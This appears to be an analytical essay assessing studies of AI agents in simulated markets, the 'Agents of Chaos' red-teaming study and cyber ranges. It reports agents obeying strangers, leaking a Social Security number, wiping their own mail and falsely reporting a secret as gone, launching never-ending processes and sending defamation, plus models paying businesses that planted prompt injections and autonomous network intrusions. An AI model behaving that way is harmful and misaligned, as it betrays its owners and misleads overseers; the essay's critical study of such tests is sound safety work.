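The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer. Depending on the model, they accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The samples were probably small, since a figure like 13.3% could be 2 in 15, so the direction of the advantage is clear but its size is uncertain.

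Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their products. This would follow only if agents accept a *worse* offer because it arrives first. The three businesses were identical in a related test of whether agents favour the top search result. If they were also identical in the test of offers, accepting the first offer left the customer no worse off. The losses from longer lists are better evidence of harm because those businesses differed, but Bansal and colleagues only suggest that early acceptance contributed to them. Making the best offer arrive last would test this directly.

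They also suspect a deeper limitation of language models, since every model showed the bias. But the models were all tested in the same simulated market, so the set-up could equally be the cause. Telling the agents to collect three offers before paying would be an easy test of whether they can wait.

In the manipulation tests, a business added manipulative text to its description. Some of it used sales tricks, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Other text contained prompt injections, which are disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used a prompt injection. Real fraudsters would keep rewriting their text until something worked, so resistance to a few fixed tricks is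 weak evidence that a model is safe to shop with.

Agents in the simulated market also don't learn from earlier purchases, and there are no ratings or refunds, so a restaurant with a fake Michelin listing faces no penalty after the sale. No humans take part, so none can approve a purchase or complain about one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market with real people and goods. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 volunteer employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but the employees exchanged goods for only one run. In one run, an agent selling a lab-grown ruby asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid against one another. Agents can therefore wait for a better offer in some settings, although this agent was a seller and used a newer model than most of those in the Microsoft study. Anthropic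 could use its transcripts to check how often buyers' agents accepted the first offer.

Project Deal also shows that an agent's performance depends on which agents it deals with. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got an average of $24.18 from buyers represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and $18.63 from buyers who also had Opus. Part of this gap could come from differences in the goods sold. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, it sold for $2.68 more if the seller had Opus instead of Haiku. That advantage is specific to this mix of agents and might shrink or vanish if everyone used Opus.

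### Agents with working tools

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave their agents working tools instead of simulated ones. In February 2026 they set up six agents on OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun ran on. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and later work extended the study to about three weeks.

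The agents' machines were isolated, but their emails reached real people, so the sandbox was only partly closed. The team also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

The eleven cases of failure include several kinds:

- Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. One refused to give a stranger a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email conversation that contained it.
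- An agent reacted out of all proportion. To protect a stranger's secret, it reset its own email program and lost access to its mail. It then reported that the secret was gone, although anyone with access could still recover it.
- Agents turned brief requests into background processes that never stopped.
- An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and sent a defamatory message to all its contacts.
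- An agent passed on a problem to another. An outsider had persuaded it to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could edit, and it shared the link with a second agent without anyone asking.

The researchers also describe five cases in which the agents behaved more safely. One agent refused to spread malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and images. Another refused to forge an email's sender, and a third refused to alter stored emails even though it had the technical means. In another case, an agent called Doug warned a second agent, Mira, that a researcher was probing them both with similar requests. Mira said it would stop complying, but the team found no record of this in its memory files, so the change may not have lasted.

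Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that such vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how common they are. Estimating a rate requires a count of all attempts, and they did not document every failed one. For example, several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, but the case study would look much the same if it had taken hundreds of attempts. The researchers also chose their own targets and changed tactics as they learned, so the cases can't show whether Kimi or Claude is safer.

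The successful defences, too, show only what can happen. An agent that refused once may not refuse the next time, and one break-in is enough to disprove the claim that it is secure.

### When agents share a model

Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. In another test, a researcher emailed them both, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, and one praised the other's verdict as "good redundancy". But both had confirmed the owner's identity by asking the chat account, so if an impostor had controlled it, both would have been fooled.

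Reid and colleagues distinguish two reasons why agents may make the same mistake. Monoculture collapse is built into any system whose agents run on similar models. Conformity bias develops during a conversation, as agents accept and repeat one another's errors. Using a different model for one of the agents may reduce monoculture, and hiding each agent's answer until all have answered prevents conformity.

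To tell the two apart, a researcher can record each agent's verdict before the agents communicate. Doug and Mira had each rejected the email before they discussed it, so conformity can't explain their initial agreement, though the discussion may have made them more confident. The shared model isn't necessarily the cause either, because the agents also had to identify the same owner. Running Mira on Kimi with the same instructions would help separate these explanations. Even then, agreement wouldn't be fully independent evidence, because different companies' models often learn from overlapping data.

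A test of Doug alone could have exposed the circular check. It couldn't have shown how little protection Mira added.

### Counting runs instead of agents

Agents in the same run share a history and influence one another, so their outcomes aren't independent observations. Suppose a researcher simulates a market of n agents to estimate how often agents break their promises. If the agents' outcomes have a correlation of ρ within a run, then one run is worth only as much as

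n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a run of 100 agents is worth about nine independent ones. Enlarging the market to 1,000 agents raises this only to about ten, whereas ten separate runs of 100 agents are worth 92. If the outcome belongs to the market as a whole, such as which company ends up dominating it, each run provides one observation however many agents it contains.

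Dave and colleagues simulated an AI industry with six developers and 51 groups of consumers. Across runs, the same developer finished with anything from about 7% to 74% of the market, depending on the timing and severity of serious incidents early in the run. A single run could therefore have shown that developer as either a near-monopoly or a minor company. Dave and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the run as the unit of analysis. Their main comparison uses ten runs per condition when language models make the decisions and 50 when simple rules do.

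A newer study is harder to interpret because it has many agents but few runs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents trading for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market and ran the copies for another week, with a model under test controlling 20 of the agents. These agents had either ordinary instructions, added sales targets and deadlines, or instructions to exploit other traders. With five models, this made 45 combinations, and the team ran each once.

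Starting every copy from the same saved market is good design because it removes differences in the agents' earlier history. But Wang and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the tested agents, which trade with one another and with the same 80 neighbours, so the intervals don't measure how much a second run might have differed from the first.

In two of the three markets, deadlines raised the share of purchases in which the seller had misdescribed the item, didn't own it or had also promised it to someone else. The increase was about 10 percentage points in each, and there was none in the third market. Three markets are too few to show which pattern is typical.

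The evidence is stronger that deadlines made the models try more often to promise the same item to several buyers. Attempts rose for each of the five models, from 71 to 107 in total. If deadlines had no effect, attempts would rise for all five only about 3% of the time.

### Checking a simulated AI industry

Dave and colleagues have published an unusually full account of how they checked their simulation. The gap between scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks when they became private, but in every run with language models it widened on three of the 13. The simulated developers never see the exact mix of skills that a benchmark rewards, and the private versions reward a slightly different mix.

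Clinical Reasoning is one of the three. Its score depends mainly on knowledge, but its private version gives more weight to reasoning, which the simulated developers are better at. Their scores therefore rise, while their users' satisfaction stays the same.

The team sorted its checks under the four headings of Sargent's scheme:

| Sargent's check | What Dave and colleagues offer | What it supports |
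|---|---|---|
| Data validity | Outside evidence for five inputs, including the developers' starting abilities and the rate of incidents | Those inputs are reasonable. The skills that each benchmark rewards, on which every score depends, are the team's own choice. |
| Conceptual model validation | Incentives that resemble documented ones, and five patterns in the output | Face validity at most. The design builds in three of the patterns, and the team claims no real counterpart for the other two. |
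| Computerized model verification | Code that keeps hidden information out of the prompts, and logs of the actors' reasoning | The actors can't see the answers. This doesn't show that the scoring formulas are correct. |
| Operational validation | An invented news event, runs without incidents, and comparisons with other models | Some results are stable within the simulation. None of these checks uses outcomes from a real market. |

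Even "face validity" is generous for the second row, because the team didn't ask any practitioners whether they recognised their own incentives.

The news event in the last row was a rival's release of a cheap and powerful open model. The simulated developers mentioned it in their reasoning, but they changed their spending in different directions across the team's repeated runs. This check therefore shows only that the news reached them.

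The checks on the benchmark result are stronger. In one, the team made the benchmarks private without changing the skills they reward. The gap on each benchmark then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly the 50% expected by chance. This should happen if the change in skills drives the result. The check also tests the code on a case with a known answer.

In another check, simple rules replaced the language models. The rules don't use the label "private", yet the gaps moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so the cause is unlikely to be how language models interpret the label. But Dave and colleagues point out that both versions use the same scoring code, and a mistake in that code would affect both. Three runs per condition with each of two other language models gave the same overall pattern.

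The most revealing check uses a formula for how much a benchmark's gap changes when it becomes private:

change = Σ ability × (private weight − public weight)

where the sum runs over six skills, and the weights are the credit that the benchmark gives to each skill. Applied to the developers' final abilities, it gives the right direction for all 13 benchmarks and most of the size of the change. Applied to their starting abilities, it gives the wrong direction for three. The simulated investment therefore matters, but much of the result follows from weights that the modellers chose. When the team added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gap on Clinical Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

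Dave and colleagues suitably limit their claims to the direction and ranking of effects, not their size, and say that the simulation "predicts no real market". They offer a mechanism that works inside the simulation and the hypothesis that making a benchmark private can make its scores *more* misleading if the hidden questions reward what developers are already good at. Researchers could test this by comparing public and private versions of real benchmarks.

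### From simulation to limited real use

Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing groups of agents before release. An agent's behaviour depends on every message and event so far, and there are far too many possible histories to test by hand. In a simulation, an organisation can let these histories develop, add a faulty agent or cut off communication without harming anyone. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) overstates the case when it calls simulation a necessary method for group behaviour that emerges from interaction, since Project Deal and *Agents of Chaos* studied interacting agents with real people. But neither study's approach would safely show how a thousand agents behave when a payment system fails.

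Reid and colleagues also note that short runs miss behaviour that takes time to develop, and that simplified tools hide the mistakes agents make with real ones. Adding detail doesn't always help, because a more complex simulation is harder to calibrate to a particular workplace.

They suggest compensating with a safety factor. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the factor is 5, the organisation should plan for a failure rate of 10%. The factor is hard to choose because the errors in OpenAI's replays varied greatly from one behaviour to another, and few organisations have any such record. The method also fails when the simulation produces no failures, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. It would be safer to multiply the highest failure rate compatible with the runs.

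The gradual approach to real use that Reid and colleagues recommend has four stages:

1. Simple simulations give early clues about how the agents coordinate and handle conflicting goals.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic constraints but keep the agents isolated.
3. A pilot programme puts the agents to limited real use, with extra controls and closer human supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

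If one stage's results disagree with those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before continuing. It should repeat tests after changing a prompt, tool or model, since any of these changes can alter the agent's behaviour. It should also interpret good pilot results cautiously, because close supervision may prevent failures that will appear once people stop watching.

*Magentic Marketplace* resembles the first stage, *Agents of Chaos* the second and Project Deal the third. But they tested different agents on different tasks, so they don't show how any one system performs from stage to stage. The scheme also assumes that a single organisation controls all the agents. A company could take its own shopping agent through all four stages and still not control the sellers' agents that the shopping agent meets.

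## Simulated company networks for testing hacking ability

A cyber range is a mock computer network that people or AI agents can attack without harming anyone. The agent receives a goal, such as taking control of part of the network, and has to plan and carry out the whole attack. The test uses a real AI model, but the machines, services and security controls around it only represent those of a real company.

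Testers use ranges because a model that does well at separate hacking tasks may still fail when it has to complete them in sequence. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and couldn't retry, it would complete all 32 in about 19% of runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. It represents a small, weakly defended company, and the institute deliberately left a route through it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude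 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. This time the builders planted no attack route, and according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and use a route of their own.

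Three OpenAI models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, with no human help and no advice on how to do it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
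| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The five-hour figure in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The model's median run took almost three times as long.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this range were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. Like the blackmail rates, this figure applies only to the scenario tested, and it doesn't measure what share of real companies the model could break into.

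The institute also reports that both Astra models did original research. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges. The new range may explain part of this change, because a model that can find a planted weakness has less need to do research.

### The extra access

The institute intended the models to start outside the company's internal network, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems directly, so they could skip the first stage of the attack. They still had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's view that the models effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

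This is a verification fault, because the network did not work as its designers intended. A tester could have found it by trying to reach the internal systems from the starting machine, which should have failed. The NCSC reviewed the design, but engineers can implement a sound design incorrectly.

Because of the fault, the result establishes only that the models could get from something like a foothold to control of the research systems, not that they could break into such a company from outside. The finding is still important because attackers can gain a foothold in other ways, such as by tricking an employee. The comparison between models is also still valid if all three had the same extra access, in which case Sol failed despite it.

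The range was supposed to test models against a network that experts had secured, but the mistake left part of it less secure than they intended. Still, nobody planted a route, and the mistake arguably made the range more realistic, because real networks contain mistakes too. In the next version, the institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

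### No defenders and no safeguards

Fixing Zero Energy's configuration would not solve its validation problem, which is that it differed from a real company. It had automated security controls, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them.

The absence of defenders may matter a great deal, because avoiding detection is a separate skill. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%, but on tests of evasion they scored 52% and 51%. Astra's advantage over Sol might therefore be smaller on a network with active defenders than it was in Zero Energy.

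But a security team does not guarantee safety. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency on two real organisations. The attackers gained extensive control at both, and only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Zero Energy may be a better stand-in for a company whose team would miss the attack than for one with an alert team.

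The range differed from real networks in other ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the institute had to turn off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked recent security updates. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which could make an attack harder because there are fewer ways in, or easier because there is less to search.

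The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with hacking, which the public can't do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not the chance that a member of the public could repeat the Zero Energy attack. Rewording refused requests and trying again raises that chance, but a long attack may need many requests to succeed and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse, which both lower it.

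To find out how strong its safeguards need to be, OpenAI has to measure what the model could do without them. The result is also relevant to what someone could do after stealing the model, and to what approved security professionals could do with their version, which refuses less. The missing safeguards would be a serious flaw if the test were meant to show what an ordinary customer could do.

### The "Critical" rating

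"Critical" is the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it meets either of two criteria:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when it launched the model in November. The institute argues that its results support the rating under the second criterion. The models received only a goal and had to develop new methods to attack a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route.

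The criterion doesn't mention active defenders or require the target to be a real company, and it doesn't cover what the public can do with the safeguards on. Differences on these points limit what the test shows about real attacks, but they don't undermine the institute's argument.

The setup error is a bigger problem. An attack that skips the first stage is arguably not "end-to-end", and a network with an accidental opening and one protection switched off is less hardened than its designers intended. Zero Energy is also only one network, while the criterion refers to targets in general. The result is strong evidence for most of what the criterion requires, but it would be stronger if the models had also succeeded from the intended starting point.

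OpenAI is still right to take precautions without waiting for that test. If decisions should require more evidence when an error could cause more harm, then clearing a model as safe requires more evidence than restricting it. OpenAI applied this reasoning before releasing GPT-6 Astra, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Evidence from real software and real companies

Nobody has compared success in Zero Energy with success against real networks, but there is evidence about related abilities. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, separating the ability to find software flaws from the ability to exploit flaws already found.

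Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The index includes the institute's ranges, so it is not fully independent evidence that the ranges predict anything. But it also includes tests built from real flaws in widely used software, and Mythos Preview made big gains on those too, so its improvement is not just a result of how the institute builds mock networks.

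The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws found at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is uncertain.

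Real software is certainly a realistic target, but so much else changed in April that the model's contribution is hard to isolate. A range makes this easier because the institute can give two models the same network and the same goal.

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered the business systems of a real company, Anthropic, through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customer contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had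 followed research standards.

Both sides agree that an intrusion took place, though they dispute how serious it was. The case is therefore evidence that AI agents can break into a real company, which Zero Energy can't provide. The case doesn't validate the range, because the target and the task were different, and the similarity between Cathedral's 12 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 doesn't support any conclusion. The agents also got in through third-party software, and Zero Energy leaves out the outside cloud services that most companies depend on. A model that failed in Zero Energy might still get into a real company through one of its suppliers.

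Other real intrusions have been less sophisticated than the attacks on Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In November the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because criminals have little reason to pay for original research while familiar weaknesses still work, and many use cheaper models.

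### Why failure shows less than success

One genuine success shows that a model can do something under the stated conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with a larger budget or different prompts.

The tools a model is given can greatly affect how well it hacks. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The first ranking therefore understated what the other models could do.

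A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the relevant skill. Cooling Tower, another of the institute's ranges, tests attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. It later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The later attempts may have used a stronger version of the model, since Epoch AI notes that some early tests used a pre-release version.

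The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries on average has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row. At $168 a try, an attacker could expect to pay about $3,400 for one success, which might be a low price. But failed attempts might alert a real company's defenders, so trying repeatedly would be riskier there than in a range.

A model's failure is more informative when testers have tried several tools and extra resources no longer help. Extra resources were still helping Mythos Preview in The Last Ones when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes.

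The institute calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of what the models can do in the range, where more money, better tools or human guidance could only add to their success, but not of attacks on a well-defended company, where the models would lack the extra access and face people trying to stop them.

The two outside assessments of GPT-6 Astra show how hard a failure can be to interpret. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", yet the model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Irregular's tests may have missed an ability the model had, or its targets may have been better protected than Zero Energy. Running GPT-6 Astra against Irregular's targets with the institute's tools and budget would help show which explanation is right.
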